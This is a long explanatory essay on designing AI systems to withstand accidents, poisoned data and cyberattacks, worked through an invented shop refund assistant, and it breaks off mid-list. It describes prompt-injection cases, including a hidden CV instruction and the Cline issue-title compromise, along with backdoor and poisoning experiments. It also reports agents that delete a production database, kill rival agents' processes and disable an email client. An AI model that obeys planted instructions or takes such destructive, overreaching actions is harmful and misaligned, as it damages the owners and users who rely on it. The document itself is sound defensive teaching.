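# Designing AI systems to withstand accidental interactions, malicious data and cyberattacks

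## What can go wrong in an AI system, by accident or by attack

An AI system is a trained model together with its data, software, tools and credentials, and the computers it runs on. Making one withstand unplanned events and attacks draws on software engineering, computer security and adversarial machine learning, a younger field that studies attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, date the first attacks on training data to 2006 and 2008, against programs that learned to recognise computer worms and spam. They count more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024.

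For most of that history, a fooled model produced a wrong label or a bad sentence. An agent, an AI system that takes actions through other software, can do more damage. If an agent follows an attacker's text, it may leak a record, delete a row or transfer money, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Agents can also cause damage without an attacker. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted a software company's entire production database in about nine seconds, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

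### The parts of an AI system

Suppose a shop uses an AI assistant that answers 2,000 customer emails a day and can refund up to 100 dollars on an order. When a customer sends a photo of damaged goods, an image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into categories) checks it. A language model writes the replies. The shop downloaded this model from a developer that publishes the model's weights openly, then fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on 50,000 past tickets. The assistant keeps notes on customers and exchanges messages with a supplier's AI agent.

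The system takes in data long before it receives its first email. Its language model was trained mostly on text that the developer collected, much of it from the internet, and also on the shop's tickets. Customers wrote a good part of those tickets. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and it is hard to tell from these numbers how any one ticket affected the model. The weights are stored in a file, so anyone who copies the file has the model. If someone alters the file before the shop downloads it, the shop gets an altered assistant.

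In use, the model receives a new set of text, called its context window, for each email. This text includes the shop's standing instructions, the email, the result of the photo check and anything else the surrounding software looks up. Stored memory, here the customer notes, carries text from one conversation into later ones, so a false note can cause harm weeks after the email that produced it. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams of researchers broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, one of them through poisoned memory.

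The language model outputs only text. That text becomes an action when the surrounding software treats it as a tool call, which is a request for other software to do something, such as send an email or change a database. The invented refund assistant can use an email account, an order database and a payment system. The payment system accepts a request because it comes with a valid credential, either a password or an access token (a string of characters that stands in for a login). It never checks whether the request makes sense. The results of tool calls go back into the context window as more text. The system runs on servers, which hold the weights, the notes and the credentials and have all the weaknesses of other computers.

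Outsiders can write to many of these parts. Narisetty and colleagues say a designer may rely on the operator's standing instructions and, with a caveat, on what the main user types. They treat everything else as untrusted, including web pages, files, emails, tool results, stored memory and the output of other agents. By that standard, almost everything the invented refund assistant reads is untrusted, even its own notes.

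### Accidental interaction, malicious data and cyberattack

Three kinds of failure matter for such a system, and they call for different defences.

An accidental interaction occurs when an AI system and other software, or several AI systems, cause harm by affecting each other in a way nobody planned, without any attack. For example, the hypothetical refund assistant and the supplier's agent might answer each other's automatic messages all night, triggering another refund each time. Malicious data is material that someone plants in a system's training data or inputs, as when a customer hides a line in an email that gets the model to approve a refund it should refuse. A cyberattack targets the computers and credentials, as when an intruder steals the token for the payment system without touching the model.

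Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) describes a clear case of accidental interaction in an experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Several agents shared one computer system, and each was told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None of them knew at the start that the others existed. Within four hours of noticing one another, they had concluded that their rivals were interfering on purpose and begun fighting, and they eventually killed each other's processes. Each agent's task was ordinary and the harm came from the combination, so testing any one agent alone would have missed it. The set-up was deliberately awkward, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says an increase in real-world interactions between agents is imminent.

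A single agent can also go wrong when using its own tools. In one of the eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent was asked to keep something confidential but had no tool for deleting an email. It disabled its whole email client without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone.

In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful items in data that a model trains on, or that a system stores and later relies on. Sometimes the aim is to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model misreads it. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), the computer scientist Bo Li showed a video in which black and white rectangles on a stop sign caused an object detector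 to read it as a 45-mile speed limit until the car was very close. The invented refund assistant's photo check is vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the model reads while working. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. The applicant can do this without access to the recruiter's system. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for injecting instructions into AI agents.

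The data theft through Drift in August 2025 is a good example of a cyberattack on an AI product. Drift is an AI chat agent for sales, and its customers had connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how an intruder used stolen Drift tokens over at least ten days to export large volumes of those records, then searched them for more passwords and keys. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Neither account mentions anyone misleading Drift's model, and because the intruder used stolen tokens, a model that resisted every known form of manipulation would not have prevented the theft.

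The literature tends to split along the same lines, so anyone who works from a single checklist can miss whole categories of failure. Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional attacks on the underlying platforms to existing cybersecurity taxonomies, and they exclude design flaws that cause failures without an attacker. A team that followed only their taxonomy would have dealt with malicious data, but a stolen access token or a runaway loop could still cause serious damage.

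Real incidents combine accidental interactions, malicious data and cyberattacks. In December 2025 Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant, set up an agent to sort the problem reports that anybody can file on its public project page. The agent could run commands on the machine where it worked, so a stranger could plant instructions in the title of a report and have the agent carry them out, according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026). The agent's formal permissions on the project were limited to reading the code and writing to reports. But it shared a storage area with the automated job that published new versions of the product, which gave an attacker a way to reach the publishing credentials. In February 2026 somebody used an exposed credential to release an unauthorised version, which installed a second program on users' machines. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer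 Machines* (2026) cites a count of about 4,000 downloads. The attack relied on malicious data, a stolen credential and a link between two automated jobs that nobody had thought about. A review of the agent's own permissions would not have revealed that link.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Programmers have faced planted commands before. Most websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. If a program builds each query by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, a visitor can type SQL where a name belongs and read or change the records. This attack, called SQL injection, can be prevented with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a fixed query with a blank for the visitor's input, and the database identifies the commands before the blank is filled, so it treats anything the visitor typed as data.

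The fix depends on SQL having a grammar, as Narisetty and colleagues explain. A parser, the part of the database that analyses a query, can use that grammar to tell commands from values. English has no grammar that separates the two. When the hypothetical refund assistant handles an email, software splits the shop's instructions and the customer's words into tokens (words or pieces of words) and joins them into one sequence. The model then computes which token is likely to come next, and no step in this process determines which tokens are commands.

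The usefulness of comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is disputed. Vassilev and colleagues call the missing separation between data and instructions "a similar flaw" to the one behind SQL injection. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it encourages developers to look for a fix that may never come. These views are compatible, since the underlying flaw is the same but prompt injection has no known fix. Narisetty and colleagues list earlier cases in which software confused data with control, such as buffer overflows and malicious scripts in web pages, and give the structural change that fixed each one, but they mark prompt injection as "open".

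*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that a model cannot prevent prompt injection perfectly if it represents all tokens in the same way, whatever their source, and does not enforce a separation between control and data. The proof combines three results. The model's representation of a piece of text does not reliably reveal where the text came from, untrusted text still feeds into the computation that determines what the model does next, and a finite amount of training cannot cover the infinitely many ways of wording one instruction. The theorem does not apply to architectures that enforce the separation, and it does not rule out making successful injections rare.

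Developers try to mark untrusted text with delimiters or with labels that give its role. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates these as useful practice but not as a hard security boundary. Training can make a model likely to follow a label, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will. David C considers filters that block known phrases less effective still, since an attacker can endlessly reword the same request.

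The boundary between instructions and data is hard even to define for the invented refund assistant, because its job is to act on customers' requests. "Please refund my order" is an instruction within the data, and often the assistant should follow it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that a finer policy must first find the instructions in the data and then decide which to follow. It describes most current approaches to separating the two as best-effort heuristics.

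Many ordinary security measures still apply, such as updating servers, revoking stolen tokens and limiting what a program may do. David C builds on the last of these by treating the model as a "confused deputy", the textbook name for a program that a less privileged party tricks into using its powers. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but on this view a language model is inherently confusable, so fixed rules outside the model have to restrict its actions. David C passes on a simple rule that while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's own. Customers cannot issue refunds, so the invented refund assistant should not be able to issue one on its own authority while processing a customer's email.

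Some attacks do not depend on a system mixing instructions with data. The image classifier takes no instructions, but a doctored photo can still fool it. Vassilev and colleagues also note that cryptographers can often prove a method secure under stated conditions, while widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs. People adopt most defences because they seem to work, and a new attack can defeat them.

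### Robustness, containment and recovery

If nobody can promise that the model will never go wrong, a designer needs more than one line of defence. Robustness means that the model still answers correctly under strain or attack, containment means that a wrong answer does little harm, and recovery means getting back to normal operation afterwards. *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues, 2021) combines much the same ideas in its definition of resilience, which covers both accidents and deliberate attacks. The definition also includes preparation, and it allows a resilient system to keep running in a degraded state as long as its essential functions survive.

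A formula that the researcher Nicolas Papernot quoted at the National Academies workshop, from the computer scientist Butler Lampson, shows how the pieces fit:

risk of loss = probability of a loss × cost of recovering from it

Robustness reduces the first factor. Containment reduces the second, and so does a well-rehearsed recovery.

If the invented refund assistant handles 99.9 percent of its 2,000 daily emails correctly, two go wrong and the shop loses at most 200 dollars, a tolerable amount. That estimate assumes that errors occur at random, but an attacker who finds one wording that works will send it again. If all 2,000 emails drew the full refund, the shop would lose 200,000 dollars in a day. The 100-dollar limit on each refund therefore does little to contain the loss unless something also limits the total. Papernot made the general point that machine-learning researchers tend to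 measure average performance, while security depends on the worst case. The chair of the same panel, Phil Venables of Goldman Sachs, asked how to put a "protective harness" around AI systems and limit the "blast radius" when one fails.

Cline's incident shows how recovery can go wrong. A security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, but the company did not act until he made it public on 9 February. It then removed the vulnerable set-up within half an hour and began replacing its credentials. In replacing one of them, staff deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one working. They thought the job was done because a management page listed no active tokens. The unauthorised release followed eight days later and stayed up for about eight hours. Cline reports that the added program was legitimate software and that users suffered little harm. The intruder's restraint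 limited the harm more than Cline's containment did, since the intruder could have used the same credential to publish something much worse.

Protecting an AI system can make it less accurate or less useful. Vassilev and colleagues note that models tuned for accuracy alone tend to be less robust against attack, and that tuning for robustness can reduce accuracy. Restricting what a system can do also limits its usefulness. A refund assistant that cannot issue refunds cannot be tricked into paying a fraudulent claim, but staff then have to issue the refunds themselves. If the remaining risk is more than the owner can accept, David C advises that the job may not be a good use for a language model.

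## Listing the hazards and setting limits before building

The owner of an AI system can judge whether its remaining risk is acceptable only after someone has worked out what that risk is. Security engineers call this work threat modelling, and they prefer to do it on paper before the system is built, because dropping a tool from a design is easier than taking it away from people who already use it.

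### Tracing paths from untrusted input to harmful action

The analyst starts by drawing the data flows, with a box for each component and an arrow wherever data passes between two of them. In the invented refund assistant, arrows run into the model's context window from the shop's standing instructions, the customer's email, the photo check, the customer notes, the order database and the supplier's agent. Other arrows run out to the email account, the order database and the payment system, and back to the customer notes. The drawing should also include the downloaded weights and the 50,000 old tickets, although they shaped the model before the first email arrived.

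The analyst then marks who can write to each input, which often includes more people than are officially listed. Customers, for example, type their own names and delivery instructions into the order database, even though it looks internal. The assistant writes the customer notes itself, but it bases them on emails, so email senders can influence them.

The next step is to list the actions that can do harm, such as paying a refund, changing a delivery address or sending an email that contains another customer's details. Each entry needs a condition, because the same action can be legitimate or harmful depending on the circumstances. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to delete a certain file, which is housekeeping when the user asks for it but sabotage when a stranger has planted it. A filter that checks only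 the wording has to block the user's request or let the sabotage through. Checking for a valid credential isn't enough either, because a credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions the agent may take there, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out. For the invented shop, an entry could read "refund an order once, at the request of the customer who placed it, if the goods came back or arrived damaged".

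The remaining step is to trace the arrows from every untrusted input to every harmful action. Siu and colleagues write a system's permissions as a graph G = (S, R), where S is the set of sources, including users, tools, files, databases and the agent itself. A pair (s₁, s₂) in R means that s₁ may access or influence s₂. In the invented shop, R contains (customer A, A's order) but not (customer A, B's order). Once the graph is in a file, a short program can list every chain that leads from an outsider to a payment. Some chains are long, such as one in which a customer's email leads to a note, the note enters a conversation three weeks later, and that conversation ends in a refund.

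A graph of permissions shows what the designers meant to allow, though, and an attacker can use any connection that exists. Cline's agent had harmless permissions on the project, but it was dangerous because it shared a storage area with the publishing job. The graph therefore has to include shared storage, machines and credentials. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires an inventory of assets and the connections between them, and a careful inventory would have listed that storage area.

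For the invented refund assistant, the result might look like this:

| Input | Who can write to it | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's email | Anyone | Undue refund, or a reply that reveals another customer's order |
| Photo | Anyone | Refund for undamaged goods |
| Order database | Staff, and customers through order forms | Undue refund |
| Customer notes | The assistant, from customers' emails | Undue refund weeks later |
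| Supplier agent's messages | The supplier, or an intruder in its systems | Repeated refunds |
| Old tickets | Past customers and staff | Hidden behaviour that a cue sets off |
| Model weights | The developer, or anyone who altered the file | Any of the above |

Nearly every hazard in the table can lead to a refund, so a limit on refunds protects the shop against more of them than a filter on any single input would. The limit does not stop a reply from revealing another customer's order.

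### Who might attack, and with what access

The table shows where an attack could enter. To decide which entry points deserve the most work, the analyst also needs to know what an attacker would want and what they could reach. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by goal, access and knowledge.

An attack on a generative model can have one of four goals. In an availability breakdown, the attacker stops other people from using the system. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system produce what they want instead of what it should. In a privacy compromise, the attacker gains access to restricted information, such as training data, weights or records that the model can look up. In misuse enablement, the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on outputs. Only the first three goals apply to a predictive model, such as one that checks photos.

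Attackers can have several kinds of access. Anybody who can send the model a request has query access, as every customer of the invented shop does. Resource control is the ability to change material that the model reads while in use, which the supplier has. Training data control is the ability to change the training data, and model control is the ability to change the model itself. For predictive models, Vassilev and colleagues add control of the source code and of the inputs at the time of use. They also consider whether the attacker can choose the labels on poisoned training examples. If the shop trained its photo check on customers' pictures but its staff decided which ones showed damage, an attacker would have to poison the data with correctly labelled pictures.

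One person may have several kinds of access, which a list sorted by input tends to hide. Among attacks on predictive models, backdoors are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later inputs. The refund assistant's customers have some control of both, because they wrote many of the tickets in its training data and can send it new emails at any time.

An attacker's knowledge of a system ranges from white-box, where they know everything about it, to black-box, where they can do little more than send requests and read the answers. Gray-box covers the range in between. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and describe white-box analysis mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. The invented shop still should not assume a black-box attacker, because it built its assistant on a model that anyone can download,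 and an attacker can practice attacks on nearly the same weights.

Siu and colleagues use the same three headings for agents, but they consider only attackers who use a running system's inputs. A team that relied on their threat model alone would therefore never examine the old tickets.

### Hazards that need no attacker

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a better tool for finding accidents such as the refund assistant and the supplier's agent answering each other over and over one night, which an analysis that starts from an attacker would miss. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STPA for complex systems such as aircraft and spacecraft, in which accidents can happen even when no part has broken.

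An STPA starts by naming the losses that the owner wants to avoid. The analysts then draw the control structure, which shows which component gives commands to which and what feedback comes back. They go through the commands one by one and ask how each could be unsafe. The method gives four possibilities, and for the command "issue a refund" in the invented shop they might be:

- The assistant does not give the command when it should, and a customer who is owed money disputes the charge with the bank.
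- It gives the command when it should not, for an order that staff have already refunded by hand.
- It gives the command at the wrong time, before the returned goods arrive.
- It keeps giving the command too long, after the payment has gone through. (For a continuous action such as braking, stopping too soon belongs here as well.)

Then the analysts look for ways each of these could happen. Suppose the payment system is slow on a busy evening. The surrounding software stops waiting for the confirmation, and the model treats the missing reply as a failure and requests the refund again. Every component has worked as designed and the customer has done nothing wrong, yet the shop has paid twice. The analysts therefore require the payment system to refuse a second refund for the same item, a constraint that engineers can build and test.

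A planted instruction can trigger the same unsafe command as a slow payment system, so one list of harmful actions can cover both attacks and accidents. It makes sense to draw up the STPA list first, then ask who might want to cause each unsafe command and through which input.

STPA works best when there are few commands to analyze. If an agent can run anything on a machine, as Cline's could, analysts can't list every command and can only reason about broad classes of them. This is a good reason to give an agent narrow tools before the analysis starts. STPA also doesn't estimate probabilities, and its results depend on what the control diagram includes. Anthropic's conflicting agents each had a sensible control structure, and only a diagram showing all of them on the same computer would have revealed the conflict.

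### The rule against combining three powers

Many teams want a hazard test that takes a minute. The best known is in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) by Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". An agent's private data can be stolen if the agent also reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. An attacker can plant an instruction in that content to fetch the data and send it out, and even loading an image from a web address can transmit data.

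Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widened this from theft to other damage. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not work unsupervised, and a person or some other reliable check has to approve its actions. Meta modelled the rule on one from the Chromium browser project. Since 2019, programmers there have had to choose at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (Willison, 2025, in *Chromium Docs*).

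Such a rule is attractive because it does not depend on how well the model resists manipulation. Willison thinks a filter that catches 95 percent of attacks is a failure by the standards of web security. Willison (2025), *New prompt injection papers*, calls Meta's rule the best practical advice available, citing research in which adaptive attacks got past twelve published defences.

Meta's original diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe. Willison (2025) disagreed in *Prompt injection*, because an agent that reads a stranger's text and can change things may do harm without seeing anything private. Meta can answer that B covers sensitive systems as well as private data, so an agent without B can change only things that do not matter, for instance in a test environment. That answer holds, but it depends on the team knowing which systems are sensitive, and for that the team still needs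 the slower analysis that lists harmful actions.

The rule also applies only within a session. If the refund assistant reads a hostile email today and writes a note, it may treat that note as the shop's own data tomorrow, and the new session may seem to lack property A. A backdoor in the model's weights can also be present even when every input comes from a trusted person.

A more practical objection is that the most useful agents need all three. The invented refund assistant reads strangers' emails, looks up orders and pays out money. Willison (2025) thinks the route for sending data out is usually the easiest of the three to remove. The shop can partly do this by letting the assistant write only to the email address on the order, but the assistant would still pay refunds. If a member of staff spends two minutes approving each of 100 refunds a day, that takes over three hours, and someone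 who has just approved ninety good ones may not read the next one closely. Meta lists a user blindly confirming a warning among the ways its rule can fail. It also states that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, so accidental interactions have to be addressed with other methods, such as STPA.

### Turning an acceptable loss into a limit

If the refund assistant is to pay anything without approval, the shop has to decide how much it can stand to lose. Vassilev and colleagues recommend no level of acceptable risk, because it depends too much on the application. The owner has to name the figure, and simple arithmetic turns it into a limit:

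actions per hour = largest acceptable loss ÷ (largest loss per action × hours until misuse stops)

Suppose the invented shop can accept a loss of 5,000 dollars, a refund is at most 100 dollars, and it takes six hours to notice misuse and stop the assistant. Then the limit is 5,000 ÷ (100 × 6), or 8.3, which the shop rounds down to 8 refunds an hour. At that rate, six hours of false refunds would cost at most 4,800 dollars. A quarter of the day's 2,000 emails, or 500, would arrive in that time, so without a limit the shop would lose 50,000 dollars if each email drew the full refund. A program outside the model has to enforce the limit, because a misled model can't be relied on to count refunds.

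The maximum loss also depends on how refunds are counted. If the count resets every hour on the hour, a six-hour attack that begins at 10:50 falls in seven clock hours, and the attacker can collect 56 refunds, or 5,600 dollars. A limit of 8 in any 60 minutes would keep the total to 48.

Normal business comes to about 100 refunds a day, or 4.2 an hour, so the limit of eight an hour is roughly twice the average. But requests don't arrive evenly. If all 100 come within ten daytime hours, or ten an hour, 20 refunds are waiting by evening, and they clear in another two and a half hours. The delay may annoy customers, but nobody loses money. If requests rise to 300 a day after a big sale, the assistant can pay at most 192, and the other 108 go to staff or wait until the next day.

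Raising the limit to 16 refunds an hour for the sale doubles the worst case to 9,600 dollars, unless the shop also has somebody check refunds often enough to stop misuse within three hours, which keeps it at 4,800. Apart from making refunds smaller, faster detection is the change to the formula that leaves the most room for honest customers.

The six-hour figure is the weak point in the calculation. A burst of false refunds stands out, but an attacker who takes only two an hour may look like ordinary trade. That costs the shop 4,800 dollars a day, or 144,000 dollars if nobody notices for a month. The shop therefore needs a longer-term check alongside the hourly limit, such as a weekly comparison of refunds with returned goods. An attacker can also use up the hourly allowance on purpose, so that real customers have to wait. The limit has then turned a theft into an availability attack, which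 usually costs the shop less.

A sum of money is not a sensible starting point for some harms. For example, the shop cannot take back a customer's address once a stranger has read it. It can still apply the same arithmetic to the number of customer records the assistant may look up in an hour.

### What laws, standards and official guidelines require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to build AI systems that withstand accidents and attacks. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or banks use to assess credit. These must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including ones that arise from interaction with people or other systems. The article also requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality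 "where appropriate". It does not name prompt injection. It suggests backup plans as one way to meet its aims, but it sets no test or threshold for meeting them and no limit on what a system may do.

The technical standards meant to supply the detail are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the delay as one reason for amending the Act. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems were due on 2 August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices now start on 2 August 2028. None of the eight changes Orrick lists rewrites Article 15. As of late 2026, the article is law but does not yet apply. Stand-alone systems that reach the market before December 2027 will be exempt from the high-risk requirements unless somebody substantially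 modifies them afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The invented refund assistant fits none of the Act's high-risk categories, so the article would probably never apply to the shop.

The British and American cyber security agencies published the voluntary *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with partners from other countries in 2023. The guidelines advise developers to model the threats to a system and consider what would happen to users and the wider public if an AI component behaved unexpectedly. They leave the choice of measures largely to the developer.

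NIST's guidance is voluntary too, and Vassilev and colleagues state that their taxonomy creates no legal requirement. The separate work NIST has begun on agents is not binding either. In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, with versions for single agents and for groups of agents, and in January 2026 it asked for public comments on how to secure agents.

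The ETSI standard is more specific. It builds on the joint guidelines and a British code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI adopted it in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. Such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The text uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, which makes it possible to check whether a company has complied. Developers must publish cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints, for the model components they share. Operators must log what the system and its users do. Both must analyse threats, repeat the analysis when a setting changes, grant the system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and test their recovery plan. The standard recommends using independent security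 testers but does not require it.

Other provisions of the standard are as open-ended as Article 15. One requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures, without stating how well. The introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks specific to AI, but no provision mentions it. The standard mentions rate limits only as an example of how to stop outsiders from sending a model too many requests. It does not require a cap on what the system may do in an hour, so the shop would have to set its limit of 8 refunds using its own threat analysis and risk tolerance.

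## Keeping poisoned data out of training sets and stored memory

Two inputs in the invented shop's hazard table, old tickets and customer notes, can do harm long after an outsider influenced them. A filter on incoming email cannot catch either, so the shop has to control what it trains on and what it stores.

### Three aims of data poisoning

An attacker can poison data to make a model worse overall, change its output on one chosen subject, or plant a backdoor. Each kind of attack requires a different amount of bad data and a different test to detect it.

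Label flipping is a simple way to lower general quality, according to Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*. The attacker gives training examples wrong labels, for instance by marking pictures of intact goods as damaged. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how such damage grows in language models. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether a share ε of the training text was corrupted, then compared their perplexity on clean text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The relative increase roughly followed a power law:

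Δ(ε) = P(poisoned) ÷ P(clean) − 1 ≈ C × εᵃ

C and a are fitted numbers, and both changed with model size and training length. The exponent a was not a whole number, which is odd because the same paper proves that a smooth learning problem near its clean optimum should generally give a = 2. Its proposed explanation is that rare examples carry much of what a model learns, so limiting the influence of extreme examples loses good data along with the poison. This theory gives an exponent below 2, which makes removing poison less effective. Removing half the poison would cut the damage to a quarter if a = 2, but only to half if a = 1.

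A small amount of planted text can change a model's output on one subject. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models on data that included text favouring one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained without the planted text preferred the favoured name in 52.5 percent of test questions. That rose to 71.5 percent when planted text made up 0.1 percent of the training tokens, and to 63.7 percent when it made up 0.001 percent.

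A backdoor also changes particular outputs, but only when a cue called the trigger is present. Tests that leave out the trigger won't detect the backdoor, and the owner doesn't know what the trigger is.

### About 250 documents, whatever the size of the model

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports what was then the largest experiment of its kind. It tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data. If this were true, large models would be better protected, because developers train them on far more text and an attacker would have to poison more of it.

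They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the most efficient use of computing power. They also trained some of the smaller sizes on half or double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each set and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

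Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. The backdoored model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The backdoor counted as working if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. The backdoor still worked in that model, even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one.

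Smaller experiments gave similar results. Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that it would switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 percent, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter chat model to obey harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

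The fine-tuning result matters most for the hypothetical shop, which cannot rely on clean tickets to dilute the poisoned ones. If 250 of its 50,000 tickets were poisoned, adding another 50,000 clean tickets would cut the poisoned share from 0.5 to 0.25 percent but leave all 250 in the training set.

The study did not test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. More training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned data had been mixed in. The brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted also faded. In their largest model, clean instruction training cut the effect of the heaviest dose from 19 percentage points to 2.6. Backdoors may not fade as easily as mild preferences, because ordinary training examples counteract a preference more often than they contain a secret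 trigger.

It is also unknown whether more complicated behaviour, such as an agent paying refunds in one particular situation, would take more than 250 documents. Nor does the number of poisoned examples determine the success of every attack. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studied a different fine-tuning attack whose success depended on the share of poisoned examples instead. It would therefore be a mistake to assume a data set is safe because it seems to contain fewer than 250 suspicious items.

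### Attempts outside the laboratory

Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, openly tries to damage AI models. It asks website owners to add hidden links that lead AI companies' crawlers to an endless supply of bad training data, mostly code with logic errors. A source inside the project told *The Register* that the project's members work for major US AI companies (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). At the time, nobody knew how many websites would take part or how easily AI companies could filter out the bad data. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the project's effect on any model since.

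SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* links the project to research in which a small amount of malicious data significantly impairs a model. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the small amounts come from attacks that target chosen outputs or use triggers. Buggy code without a trigger can only lower a model's general quality, and Halder and colleagues found that this damage depends on the poisoned share of the data. Poison Fountain would therefore need a great many websites to take part and AI companies not to notice the poisoned data.

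Other campaigns have had visible effects, though probably not through training. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning gathered 46,000 followers between January and August 2026, and that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to include the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who published an invented ranking of journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and found leading chatbots repeating it within 24 hours. Companies don't retrain a large model in a day, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through a web search, though it could still enter a training set later.

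Secret attacks are harder to count. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) searched two large image collections for web domains that had changed owners and then served altered pictures. They found one suspicious domain, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. A well-made backdoor would not appear in a count of visible failures, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

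### Recording sources and fixing what was collected

Before anyone downloads data, a defender should list the sources and record each item's origin, its date of collection and the people who could have written or changed it. The invented shop can record who sent each ticket, which member of staff answered it, and whether the order database confirms the customer's story. If a sender turns out to be a fraudster, the shop will need these records to find and remove all of that person's tickets.

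Web pages are harder, because one page can have many authors. Graf and colleagues worked out how often text planted in a public comment section would end up in a training set. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and simulated the planting on their own copies. The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

- 3.4 percent of the pages had a comment section.
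- The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments.
- 5.5 percent of the pages with those comments passed the quality filters.

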